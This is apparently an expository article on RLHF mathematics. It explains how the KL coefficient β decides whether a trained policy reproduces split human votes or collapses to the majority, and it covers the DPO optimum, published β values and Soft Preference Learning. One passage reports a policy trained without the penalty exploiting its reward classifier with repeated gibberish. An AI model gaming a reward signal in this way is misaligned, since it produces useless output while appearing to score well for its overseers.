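# The KL coefficient in RLHF: when a trained model matches split preferences and when it collapses to the majority

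## From split human votes to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. One model learns to predict these votes, and its scores are then used to train a language model. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts it as one part of a longer process called post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

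Voters often disagree, and RLHF has to turn a divided vote into a model's behaviour. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "Please suggest a drink" and two possible responses, coffee and tea. Suppose 70% of voters prefer the coffee response. When many users later give the trained model the same prompt, what share of its answers should suggest coffee?

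If the share is 70%, the result is preference matching, meaning that the model's odds of giving one response over the other equal people's odds of preferring it. If the model outputs coffee practically every time, although three in ten voters preferred tea, the result is preference collapse. A model can also fall between these, for instance by outputting coffee 90% of the time, so that tea still appears but less often than voters chose it. Collapse matters more on political questions. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other measures. A model that gives the first answer 99% of the time would almost never give the answers that nearly half the respondents chose.

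Given the drink prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response by multiplying the probabilities of the response's successive word fragments, called tokens. The model is called a policy, written π, when we treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A real policy spreads its probability over countless phrasings, but the example keeps only two, so π(coffee) and π(tea) add up to one.

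Using odds and log-odds instead of percentages makes the later algebra shorter. The odds of coffee over tea are the ratio of the two shares, 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. The log-odds (also called the logit) are the natural logarithm of the odds. For a vote share p, this is log(p/(1−p)), which is 0.847 for the 70/30 split. An even split has log-odds of zero, and swapping the two options only flips the sign. The same change in vote share changes the log-odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A share of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, and a share of 99% has 4.60.

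### Fitting a reward to the votes

The standard recipe has three steps, and OpenAI's InstructGPT is the usual example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors and began with GPT-3, which could continue text but followed instructions poorly. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts in all. A frozen copy of the resulting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, and the last step of training measures how far the policy has moved from it.

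The second step trains a reward model. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 paired votes, so one prompt could supply up to 36. The team used these votes to train the reward model, a language model with its output layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward r.

Votes come in pairs, while a reward belongs to a single response. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952, which *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used to fit rewards to people's choices between short video clips. The model gives each option a positive strength and sets its chance of winning a comparison to its share of the pair's combined strength. With strengths written as exponentials of rewards, this becomes

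P(coffee beats tea) = e^r(coffee) / (e^r(coffee) + e^r(tea)) = σ(r(coffee) − r(tea)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Only the gap between the rewards matters. Adding five to both leaves every predicted vote unchanged, so a reward has no meaning by itself. The logistic function is also the inverse of the log-odds, and under the Bradley–Terry model the reward gap therefore is the log-odds of the vote.

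Fitting means choosing rewards that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Each vote contributes a logistic loss of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is small when the winner already has the higher reward and large when the loser does. Write Δ for the gap r(coffee) − r(tea). If a share p of many voters chooses coffee, the average loss is

L(Δ) = −p log σ(Δ) − (1−p) log σ(−Δ).

The slope of this curve is σ(Δ) − p. The loss falls while σ(Δ) is below p and rises once σ(Δ) exceeds it, so the only minimum is where σ(Δ) = p, or Δ = log(p/(1−p)). For the drink vote, that is 0.847. The minority tea votes keep the gap from growing beyond this. The average loss is 0.693 at a gap of zero and 0.611 at 0.847, but it rises to 0.949 at a gap of 3, where each tea vote has a loss of more than 3. A well-fitted reward therefore fully preserves the split, and any shift from 70% to 99% happens after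 the reward is fitted.

That last condition is hard to meet. If only one person had compared the two answers and chosen coffee, the loss would keep falling however large the gap grew. Real datasets are closer to this case than to a poll. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, usually collected one vote per comparison. A reward model must then infer the split from votes on similar comparisons.

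Some evidence suggests that this works. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) grouped comparisons by reward gap and checked how often the higher-scoring response had won the vote. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness votes, the frequencies followed the logistic curve closely. For one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness votes, the higher-scoring response won slightly more often than predicted. However, the check pools many comparisons that share a gap, so it could come out well even if the model misjudged the split on particular prompts.

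### How often annotators disagree

Trained annotators disagree on roughly one comparison in four. The InstructGPT contractors who labeled the training data agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, and a separate group whose labels weren't used for training agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues measured 72% agreement between annotators comparing summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers themselves agreed only slightly more often, at 73%, but reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed with each other.

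Bai and colleagues reported lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. They had not selected the crowdworkers for agreement, and they suspected that the roughly 320 comparisons they used were a poor sample.

In the original paper, the corresponding 37% disagreement rate is between crowdworkers and researchers, but later researchers have described it differently. Xiao and colleagues give it as the rate between annotators and attribute it to the InstructGPT paper, while attributing a rate of 23% to Bai and colleagues. Slocum and colleagues cite the right paper for the 37% but call it a disagreement rate between raters. The rates between annotators in the other two papers are between 23% and 28%.

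An agreement rate also differs from a vote share. Two people drawn at random from the drink voters agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. If every InstructGPT comparison had divided the annotators equally sharply, 72.6% agreement would correspond to a split of about 84/16. Actual splits surely vary, with some nearly unanimous and others nearly even, so a 70/30 vote is more divided than the typical comparison but not rare. Agreement rates don't show how much of the division comes from carelessness and how much from real differences in taste.

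### Maximizing the reward

The third step is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy in many small steps.

If training maximizes reward alone, the average reward is r(tea) + qΔ, where q is π(coffee). This is linear in q, so whenever Δ is above zero, the maximum is at q = 1. With a majority of only 51% for coffee, Δ is log(51/49), or 0.04. The average reward is 0.0204 higher for a policy that matches the vote than for one that always says tea, and 0.04 higher for one that always says coffee. Exact maximization therefore produces a policy that never says tea, even though the advantage is tiny. Xiao and colleagues prove a general result that they call almost trivial. If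 a policy is flexible enough to represent any distribution, the unpenalized optimum only outputs responses with the highest reward, so a 51/49 vote and a 99/1 vote produce the same policy.

Standard RLHF does not maximize reward alone. It maximizes

average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference, and the KL coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. The divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of the log ratio between policy and reference probabilities:

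KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), summed over all responses y.

Suppose the reference policy outputs coffee and tea equally often. A policy that still does so has a divergence of zero. A policy with a 70/30 split has a divergence of 0.7 log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.5) = 0.236 − 0.153, or about 0.08. A policy that outputs only coffee has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69. Even complete collapse therefore produces a finite and fairly small divergence, so a large enough reward gap or a small enough β can outweigh the KL penalty.

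Moving into text that the reference almost never produces raises the divergence far more. If a garbled string has a reference probability of one in a billion and the policy outputs it half the time, that string alone adds about 10 to the divergence. Researchers introduced the penalty chiefly to prevent this. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) had already trained sequence-generating models to maximize a reward while staying close to the model they started from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to GPT-2 with rewards fitted to human choices, and tested what happens without the penalty. In that test, the policy continued passages from books, and a classifier rewarded it for text that sounded positive. The policy ended up repeating strings such as "easily easily easily", whatever the passage, and the classifier rated this gibberish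 99.97% likely to be positive.

A reward model learns from ordinary text, so its scores for strange text are close to arbitrary, and some are very high. Without the penalty, reinforcement learning finds the strange text with those high scores. The penalty keeps the policy among responses that are plausible under the reference model, which preserves fluency and keeps the reward model scoring the kind of text for which its scores are meaningful. When Ziegler and colleagues replaced the penalty with a bonus for varied output (an entropy bonus), the text was still gibberish.

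Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from "collapsing to a single mode", and it keeps the policy near text that the reward model has seen. But discouraging collapse is a looser aim than reproducing a 70/30 split, and none of these papers gives matching the vote proportions as a reason for the penalty. Whether the penalty produces that match anyway depends on the policy that exactly maximizes the penalized objective, which has a closed formula.

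The same formula applies to direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). DPO skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the paired votes, using the logistic loss with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. When both methods fit the votes exactly, DPO reaches the same optimum as the three-step recipe with the same β and reference policy.

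## The optimum, and why a coefficient of one reproduces the odds

The penalized objective has an exact maximum that can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Researchers who disagree about the cause of preference collapse all accept this result. It rests on two assumptions, which Xiao and colleagues state as working hypotheses. The policy must be able to represent any distribution over responses, and training must find the best one. Real training satisfies neither assumption perfectly, so an actual model may not reach this maximum.

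### Deriving the optimum

Take a single prompt, such as the request for a drink. Written out in full, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over all responses y. The plan is to rewrite J as a constant minus a KL divergence. The smallest possible divergence is zero, and it is easy to see which policy achieves it.

Dividing by β rescales the objective without moving its maximum, and both terms then fit under one sum:

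J(π)/β = Σ π(y) [r(y)/β − log(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the reward can join the reference probability inside the logarithm:

J(π)/β = −Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

This would be a negative KL divergence if the weights π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) were probabilities. They are positive, but they don't add up to one. Dividing each weight by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

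π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Putting π* into the previous line leaves a log Z over:

J(π)/β = −KL(π ‖ π*) + log Z.

Z depends on the reward, the reference policy and β, none of which change during training. The policy therefore affects the objective only through its divergence from π*. By Gibbs' inequality, a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is maximized at π = π*, the closed-form optimum. This divergence is easy to confuse with the penalty in the original objective, which measures distance from the reference policy itself rather than from π*, the reference policy reweighted by the reward.

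We can check this with the drink example. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every reward leaves π* unchanged, because it multiplies all the weights and Z by the same factor. We can therefore set tea's reward to 0 and coffee's to 0.847. If the reference outputs both equally often and β is 1, coffee's weight is 0.5 × e^0.847, or 1.167, and tea's is 0.5. Their sum, Z, is 1.667, so the optimal policy outputs coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%. The objective is log 1.667, or 0.511, for this policy and 0.424 for a policy identical to the reference. It is 0.154 for a policy that always outputs coffee, because a KL penalty of 0.693 cancels most of the 0.847 reward.

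The optimum stops short of 100% because the penalty eventually rises faster than the reward. Let q be the probability of coffee. As q increases, the average reward rises at a constant rate, which is the reward gap Δ. The penalty rises at a rate of β times the difference between the log-odds of q and the log-odds of coffee under the reference. This rate is zero at the reference and grows without limit as q approaches one. The two rates are equal at the optimum, where the log-odds of q exceed those of the reference by Δ/β.

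The formula is older than its use in language models. Xiao and colleagues attribute it to Rafailov and colleagues, who call the derivation straightforward and cite four earlier papers. The oldest is a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on controlling robots, and *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) also traces the result to that paper. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) calls the formula well known.

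### The optimum as a Bayesian update

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an application of Bayes' rule. The rule updates a belief by multiplying the prior probability of each possibility by how strongly the evidence supports it, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. In the formula for π*, the reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the weight of the evidence, and dividing by Z rescales the results. For the drinks, prior odds of 1 to 1 and evidence of 7 to 3 for coffee give posterior odds of 7 to 3.

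Korbak and colleagues make the correspondence exact by treating exp(r) as a probability, which requires every reward to be zero or less. This restriction is minor, because subtracting a constant from all the rewards doesn't change π*. If r(y) is the log of the probability that a response y is inoffensive, and β = 1, then π* is the distribution of the reference policy's responses given that they are inoffensive.

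On this reading, 1/β is how many times the same evidence counts. At β = 0.1, evidence of 7 to 3 for coffee counts as ten independent observations of that strength, so the odds for coffee rise to (7/3)^10, or about 4,784 to 1. At β = 2, the evidence counts half as much, and the odds are the square root of 7/3, or about 1.53 to 1. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly describes a very weak penalty as treating the observation as absolute truth and a strong one as producing a modest update.

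Counting evidence once is natural in Bayesian terms. Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 in their proof, but they don't recommend that value for practice. They point out that any other β can be absorbed into the reward, and they concede that the Bayesian view so far offers limited guidance for choosing such settings.

Korbak and colleagues also distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If a trained model suggests only coffee, its target may have been lopsided, or training may have missed a balanced target. The formula describes only the target. It also assumes an explicit KL penalty. Some developers omit the penalty and rely on a short training run to keep the policy near its starting point. *Conditioning Predictive Models* expresses doubt that the exact result applies to such training. Nicolicioiu and colleagues still consider the formula a reasonable model of it, because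 training starts at the reference policy and rarely runs to convergence.

### From vote odds to output odds

Calculating π* for a real language model would require Z, a sum over every possible response, and Rafailov and colleagues note that even estimating it is expensive. Comparing two responses avoids the problem. In the ratio of their probabilities, Z cancels:

π*(coffee)/π*(tea) = [π_ref(coffee)/π_ref(tea)] × exp((r(coffee) − r(tea))/β).

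A well-fitted Bradley–Terry reward has a gap equal to the log-odds of the vote, so the exponential of that gap is the vote odds. The policy's odds are therefore the reference odds times the vote odds raised to the power 1/β. Taking logarithms turns this into a sum:

log-odds of π* = log-odds of π_ref + (1/β) × log-odds of the vote share.

This identity holds for any two responses, however many others the policy might give. Slocum and colleagues derive an equivalent version for two responses, in which each response's probability is proportional to π_ref · p^(1/β), where p is its vote share. DPO uses the same relation. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z, and the β log Z term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. DPO uses the remaining term, β log(π*/π_ref), in place of a reward.

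With a uniform reference, all responses start out equally likely, and the reference log-odds are zero. If β is also one, the identity reduces to

log-odds of π* = log-odds of the vote share.

The policy then matches the voters' preferences at every split, so a 70/30 vote produces a 70/30 policy. This preference matching occurs at a coefficient of one because the Bradley–Terry fit expresses rewards in units of log-odds. A reward on a different scale would need a different coefficient. A skewed reference policy would also break the match, because its odds multiply the voters' odds.

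Rewriting the penalty also shows why the coefficient must be one. The KL divergence from a uniform distribution over k responses equals log k minus the policy's entropy, which measures how spread out its output is. Since log k is constant, RLHF with a uniform reference maximizes reward plus β times entropy. Xiao and colleagues prove that a penalty that depends only on the response's probability produces matching for every possible reward only if it is equivalent to an entropy bonus with a weight of one. They call the combination of β = 1 and a uniform reference "uniform-penalty RLHF" and consider it workable only when there are few possible responses.

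### What other coefficients do to a vote

The identity makes it easy to calculate the optimum for other coefficients. The table gives the majority option's share of outputs when the reference is uniform and the reward fits the votes exactly.

| Vote share | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.5% | 51% | 52.0% | 59.9% | 88.1% |
| 60% | 55.1% | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
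| 70% | 60.4% | 70% | 84.5% | 99.98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 66.7% | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

The columns for small coefficients matter most because developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum and colleagues. At β = 0.1, a policy trained on the 70/30 drink vote would suggest tea about once in 4,800 answers.

Near an even split, each percentage point of vote share above 50% becomes about 1/β percentage points of output share above 50%. A 51% vote gives roughly 52% of the outputs at β = 0.5 and 60% at β = 0.1. This approximation fails when the output share is far from 50%. For the same vote at β = 0.02, it gives 100%, but the exact share is 88.1%.

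Xiao and colleagues illustrate collapse with a β of 0.1 and vote shares above 70%, which give the majority option more than 99% of outputs, but any vote share above 61.3% has the same effect. An output share of 99% has log-odds of 4.595. At β = 0.1, the log-odds of the vote need to be only a tenth of that, 0.4595, which corresponds to a vote share of 61.3%. The threshold is 90.9% at β = 0.5 and 52.3% at β = 0.02. When the coefficient is small, the minority option therefore almost vanishes unless the vote is nearly tied.

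As β approaches zero, 1/β grows without limit, so even a small lead in reward produces arbitrarily large log-odds. The policy approaches one that always gives the response with the highest reward, as it would with no penalty. If two responses tie for the highest reward, an unpenalized policy can mix them in any proportion and earn the same reward. With any positive penalty, the optimal policy must keep the two at their odds under the reference. Nicolicioiu and colleagues use this property to show that the optimum preserves the proportions among equally correct answers. As long as β is positive, every response that the reference can produce keeps some probability, so the optimal policy never collapses completely.

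As β grows, 1/β approaches zero, so the votes have less effect and the policy approaches the reference. If the reference is uniform, the limit is an even split between the two options, regardless of the votes. At β = 10, even a 99% majority would get only 61.3% of the outputs. Raising the coefficient above one therefore gives the minority option too large a share.

### More than two options

The identity applies to any pair of responses, so the formula for π* stays the same when there are more options. The votes become harder to fit, though, because one reward per option has to account for all the pairwise results at once, and sometimes no set of rewards can.

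Suppose coffee beats tea by 2 to 1, and tea beats water by 2 to 1. Reward gaps add, so the odds multiply. Coffee should therefore beat water by 4 to 1, or with 80% of the vote. If only 60% of voters prefer coffee to water, no three rewards can reproduce all three results. The requirement that odds multiply is called Luce's Product Rule, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce.

Luce's choice axiom is a related condition for choices from longer menus. It requires that the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same whatever else is available. If voters choose coffee over tea by 7 to 3, adding water to the menu may take votes from both, but the remaining votes must still divide 7 to 3. When the axiom holds and every option has some chance of being chosen, it is possible to give each option a number r(y) such that

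share of voters who choose y = e^r(y) / Σ e^r(y′), summed over the options y′ on the menu.

Economists call the Luce choice rule the multinomial logit model (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024, *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*). With a uniform reference and β = 1, π* has exactly this form, so the policy gives each option as often as voters would choose it from the full list.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Luce's rule to complete rankings. A voter's first choice follows the rule over the full list, their second choice follows it over the remaining options, and so on. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Xiao and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model to define preference matching for any number of responses. They call for preference matching only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste.

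The survey on income inequality from Slocum and colleagues, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, has three other options: better access to education and job training (20%), a universal basic income (15%) and lower taxes on the wealthy (10%). If the Plackett–Luce model describes the respondents, these shares also determine every pairwise vote. The minimum wage would beat education by 55 to 20, for example, which is 73.3% of the vote, and education would beat a basic income with 57.1%. Slocum and colleagues prove that the optimal probability of each answer is then proportional to its reference probability times its first-choice share raised to the power 1/β. With a uniform reference, that gives:

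| Answer | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher minimum wage | 39.2% | 55% | 80.7% | 99.996% |
| Education and job training | 23.6% | 20% | 10.7% | 0.004% |
| Universal basic income | 20.5% | 15% | 6.0% | 0.0002% |
| Lower taxes on the wealthy | 16.7% | 10% | 2.7% | 0.000004% |

Lowering the coefficient to about 0.21 is enough to give the minimum wage 99% of the outputs. The less popular an answer is, the faster its share shrinks as β falls. From β = 1 to β = 0.5, the share for education roughly halves, while the share for lower taxes falls by almost three quarters.

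Luce's axiom often fails when some options are near copies of each other, and a language model can phrase the same suggestion in many ways. Suppose the drink policy has two equally good wordings for coffee and one for tea, and each coffee wording beats tea by 7 to 3 in a direct comparison. Someone who wants coffee doesn't care which wording appears, so voters who saw all three responses would split about 35/35/30, and 70% would still choose coffee. The optimum at β = 1 with a uniform reference keeps the odds at 7 to 3 for each coffee wording against tea, so the three responses get shares of 7/17, 7/17 and 3/17. The policy matches the vote on every pair of responses, but it suggests coffee 82% of the time when only 70% of voters want it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, accordingly treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a more complex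 process.

### Matching pairs without matching first choices

An example with three options shows the difference between these two kinds of matching. Let A, B and C be a low, a medium and a high tax rate. Half the voters rank them A, B, C, and the other half rank them C, B, A, so nobody ranks B first.

In a vote between A and B, the first half choose A and the second half choose B. The votes between B and C and between A and C are also even. All three options therefore have equal rewards, which leave the reference odds unchanged. With a uniform reference, the optimum gives each option one third of the outputs. This holds for any coefficient β, because the log-odds of an even vote are zero, and dividing zero by β still gives zero.

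By the pairwise definition, this policy matches preferences perfectly, because both its odds and the votes are even between any two options. Matching first choices would instead give half A, half C and no B. The two standards agree when the Plackett–Luce model describes the voters, as in the income survey, but it doesn't describe these voters. Under that model, B can be nobody's first choice only if it also loses almost every pairwise vote, and here B ties with both A and C.

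A better training algorithm can't recover the first choices, because the pairwise votes don't contain them. Suppose instead that all six rankings of A, B and C were equally common. Every pairwise vote would still be even, but a third of voters would now rank B first. B could even be the favourite of half the voters, if the other half ranked it last and each half was evenly divided between A and C. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a method for making outputs proportional to first choices, and proves that first-choice shares can't in general be determined from pairwise data, so perfect proportionality can't be achieved. But everyone who ranks an option first votes for it in every comparison, so its first-choice share can't exceed its lowest pairwise vote share, which is 50% for each option in the tax example.

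Asking voters for full rankings would reveal their first choices, but a Plackett–Luce reward fitted to those rankings would still misrepresent them. Rafailov and colleagues give a version of DPO for rankings that uses this model. For the two groups of tax voters, the best fit gives B a strength of √2 and A and C a strength of 1 each. With β = 1 and a uniform reference, B would get 41% of the outputs, more than either A or C. Every voter ranks B second, above the option that the other half put first, and the model can fit this only by raising B's reward.

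Small coefficients can magnify the discrepancy. In a slightly different electorate, 49% of voters rank the rates A, B, C, 49% rank them C, B, A, 1% rank them B, A, C, and 1% rank them B, C, A. B now beats each rival with 51% of the vote, and A and C still tie. Bradley–Terry rewards fit these results exactly when B's reward is 0.04 above the other two. With a uniform reference, B gets 34.2% of the outputs at β = 1 and 78.7% at β = 0.02, although only 2% of voters rank it first.

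## The view that the coefficient is to blame

Slocum and colleagues trace preference collapse to the KL penalty. At the usual coefficients of 0.01 to 0.1, the optimal policy raises the vote odds to a power between 10 and 100. With a coefficient of 0.1, an 80/20 vote, or odds of 4 to 1, becomes output odds of about a million to 1 in favor of the majority's choice.

The minority response can vanish even if the reward model has learned the split exactly, the reference is uniform and the algorithm finds the best possible policy. More data and longer training would only bring the policy closer to a lopsided optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, and describe a β of 0.001 as commonly used. At that value, if two responses are equally probable under the reference, a reward gap of 0.1 makes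 the higher-reward one more than 10^43 times as probable as the other. On the log-odds scale, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a vote of 52.5% to 47.5%.

The same arithmetic applies to choices that aren't matters of opinion. Slocum and colleagues imagine a model learning geometry from solutions that use classical constructions 60% of the time and coordinates 40% of the time. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy uses coordinates about once in 59 attempts, which is a handicap on a problem that only coordinates can solve. They also expect the policy to use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even if readers barely care which one appears. That is true only at the lower end of their range of β. A 55/45 vote gives the favoured word 88% of the outputs at β = 0.1, and an exact tie leaves the reference proportions unchanged.

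### The coefficients developers have used

The effect of a KL coefficient depends on the scale of the reward. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, but dividing the rewards by their standard deviation does, because it changes the gaps between them. If one unit of the voters' log-odds corresponds to s units of reward, the policy raises the vote odds to the power s/β instead of 1/β.

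The table covers six projects, four of which have already come up. The other two are *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from OpenAI, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its openly released chat models.

| Source | β | Treatment of the reward | Power applied to the vote odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | 0.1 for news summaries, 0.03 for Reddit summaries | Rescaled to mean 0, variance 1 | Depends on the rescaling |
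| Stiennon and colleagues | 0.05 | Shifted only | 20 |
| *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* | Mostly 0.02 | Shifted only | 50 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 0.02 | Shifted only | 50 |
| Bai and colleagues | 0.001 | None | 1,000 |
| *Llama 2* | 0.01 for the two smaller models, 0.005 for the two larger | Whitened (rescaled to a standard spread) | Depends on the rescaling |

The range of 0.01 to 0.1 is roughly right for the early systems and, if anything, too high. The powers in the last column assume a calibrated reward and a policy that reaches the optimum. InstructGPT also departs from the formula because Ouyang and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewards predicting ordinary pretraining text.

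The power of 1,000 for Anthropic's model shouldn't be taken literally. Bai and colleagues report that the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. They thought the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". Because it was so weak, the length of the training run probably limited the policy more than β did. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set the coefficient to zero in most of its reinforcement learning experiments, after finding that the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

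None of these teams chose β to match a split in preferences. The book-summarization team picked it "in an ad-hoc way" to keep the divergence within a range that seemed reasonable. For some tasks, Ziegler and colleagues varied β during training so that the divergence would settle at a target of 6 or 10.

Small coefficients have also carried over to DPO. The widely reused open Zephyr recipe from 2023 has a β of 0.01. In PPO experiments, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used coefficients of 0.02 and 0.03 because the model was visibly learning at those values. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the KL penalty as a typical part of RLHF.

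However, newer algorithms make published coefficients harder to interpret. *WorldPM* (2025), a paper on scaling up reward models, keeps a KL term in its objective but standardizes the rewards within each group of responses to a prompt. In a group with equal numbers of coffee and tea responses, the standardized rewards are +1 and −1 whether coffee won 51% of the vote or 99%, so the size of the majority is lost before β has any effect.

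The coefficient's effect also depends on where developers put the penalty. The systems in the table subtract it from the reward. GRPO, which is popular for training models on mathematics and code, adds it to the training loss. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual GRPO version has a biased gradient and so doesn't optimize the intended objective. In another version, which puts the plain log ratio in the loss, the gradient of the penalty averages to zero, so the coefficient should have no systematic effect. The paper's experiments used coefficients from 0.05 to 1 on tasks with checkable answers. We can't simply use those values in the closed-form formula, because it assumes that training optimizes the stated objective.

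### Why developers don't set the coefficient to one

Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of KL coefficients and got the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at both 0 and 2. A β of one, the obvious remedy if it reproduces the vote, is far above the best values.

A large coefficient makes it hard to improve on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives a mediocre answer 20 times as often as a good one, and 90% of voters prefer the good one. At β = 1, the odds of the good answer are 9/20, so the trained policy gives it only 31% of the time. At β = 0.1, the odds are 9^10/20, and the policy practically always gives it. People use RLHF largely to make good but rare answers common, and a coefficient of one often gives the votes too little weight to do that.

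A very small coefficient can also hurt performance. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) found that with a small reward model, performance dropped sharply as the coefficient β shrank, and that it dropped less with a larger one. The lowest coefficient gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, but the reward models had also been trained on GPT-4's preferences. The same coefficient lowered scores on grade-school mathematics. Developers therefore look for the coefficient with the best overall performance, and the spread of the outputs results from that choice.

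The two effects are tied together because the KL divergence has two parts:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π),

where H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y) is the policy's entropy and H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) is its cross-entropy with the reference. Cross-entropy is high when the policy produces text that the reference finds improbable. Standard RLHF therefore maximizes

average reward + β · entropy − β · cross-entropy.

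If a reference model outputs coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, a policy identical to it has an entropy and a cross-entropy of 0.325, which cancel to give a divergence of zero. A policy that always outputs coffee has an entropy of zero and a cross-entropy of 0.105. Cross-entropy alone is therefore lower for the collapsed policy than for the reference, and only the entropy term encourages variety. When developers lower β to let the policy move further from the reference, they weaken the entropy term by the same factor.

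### Giving entropy its own weight

Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method that Slocum and colleagues propose, separates the two weights. It keeps β for the cross-entropy and gives the entropy a coefficient α:

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, π_ref).

Its optimum follows from the same steps as before. Writing out both entropies puts everything under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) + β log π_ref(y) − α log π(y)].

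Dividing by α and moving the first two terms inside the logarithm gives

J(π)/α = −Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)) ).

Once rescaled to add up to one, the weights in the denominator form a distribution, and the objective is again a constant minus the divergence from it. The optimum is therefore

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(β/α) · exp(r(y)/α) / Z,

or, for two responses and a calibrated reward,

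log-odds of π* = (β/α) × log-odds of π_ref + (1/α) × log-odds of the vote share.

The vote odds are now raised to the power 1/α, so setting α = 1 removes the amplification for any β. The ratio β/α sets how strongly the reference model influences the result. When α = β, the formula reduces to the standard optimum.

In the earlier example, voters favoured the good answer by 9 to 1, and the reference was 20 times as likely to produce the mediocre one. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the vote odds stay at 9 and the reference odds shrink to 20^0.1, or 1.35. The policy gives the good answer 87% of the time, close to its 90% vote share. Slocum and colleagues call α = 1 proportional representation, though the match is exact only if the reference is uniform or β is zero.

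A reward model isn't necessary, because SPL also has a DPO-style version. It fits the policy to paired votes with the logistic loss, replacing the reward gap with

α log(π(y)/π(y′)) − β log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)),

so the only change to DPO is a different coefficient on the first term. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, arrived at the same loss with the opposite aim. They wanted to reduce entropy, because language models often perform better when sampled at a low temperature.

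### Temperature on whole sequences

The SPL optimum is the standard optimum raised to the power β/α and rescaled:

π_ref^(β/α) · exp(r/α) = [π_ref · exp(r/β)]^(β/α).

A temperature of T raises probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them, so α/β acts as a temperature. Ordinary sampling applies temperature to one token at a time and rescales after each one, while SPL applies it to the probability of the entire response.

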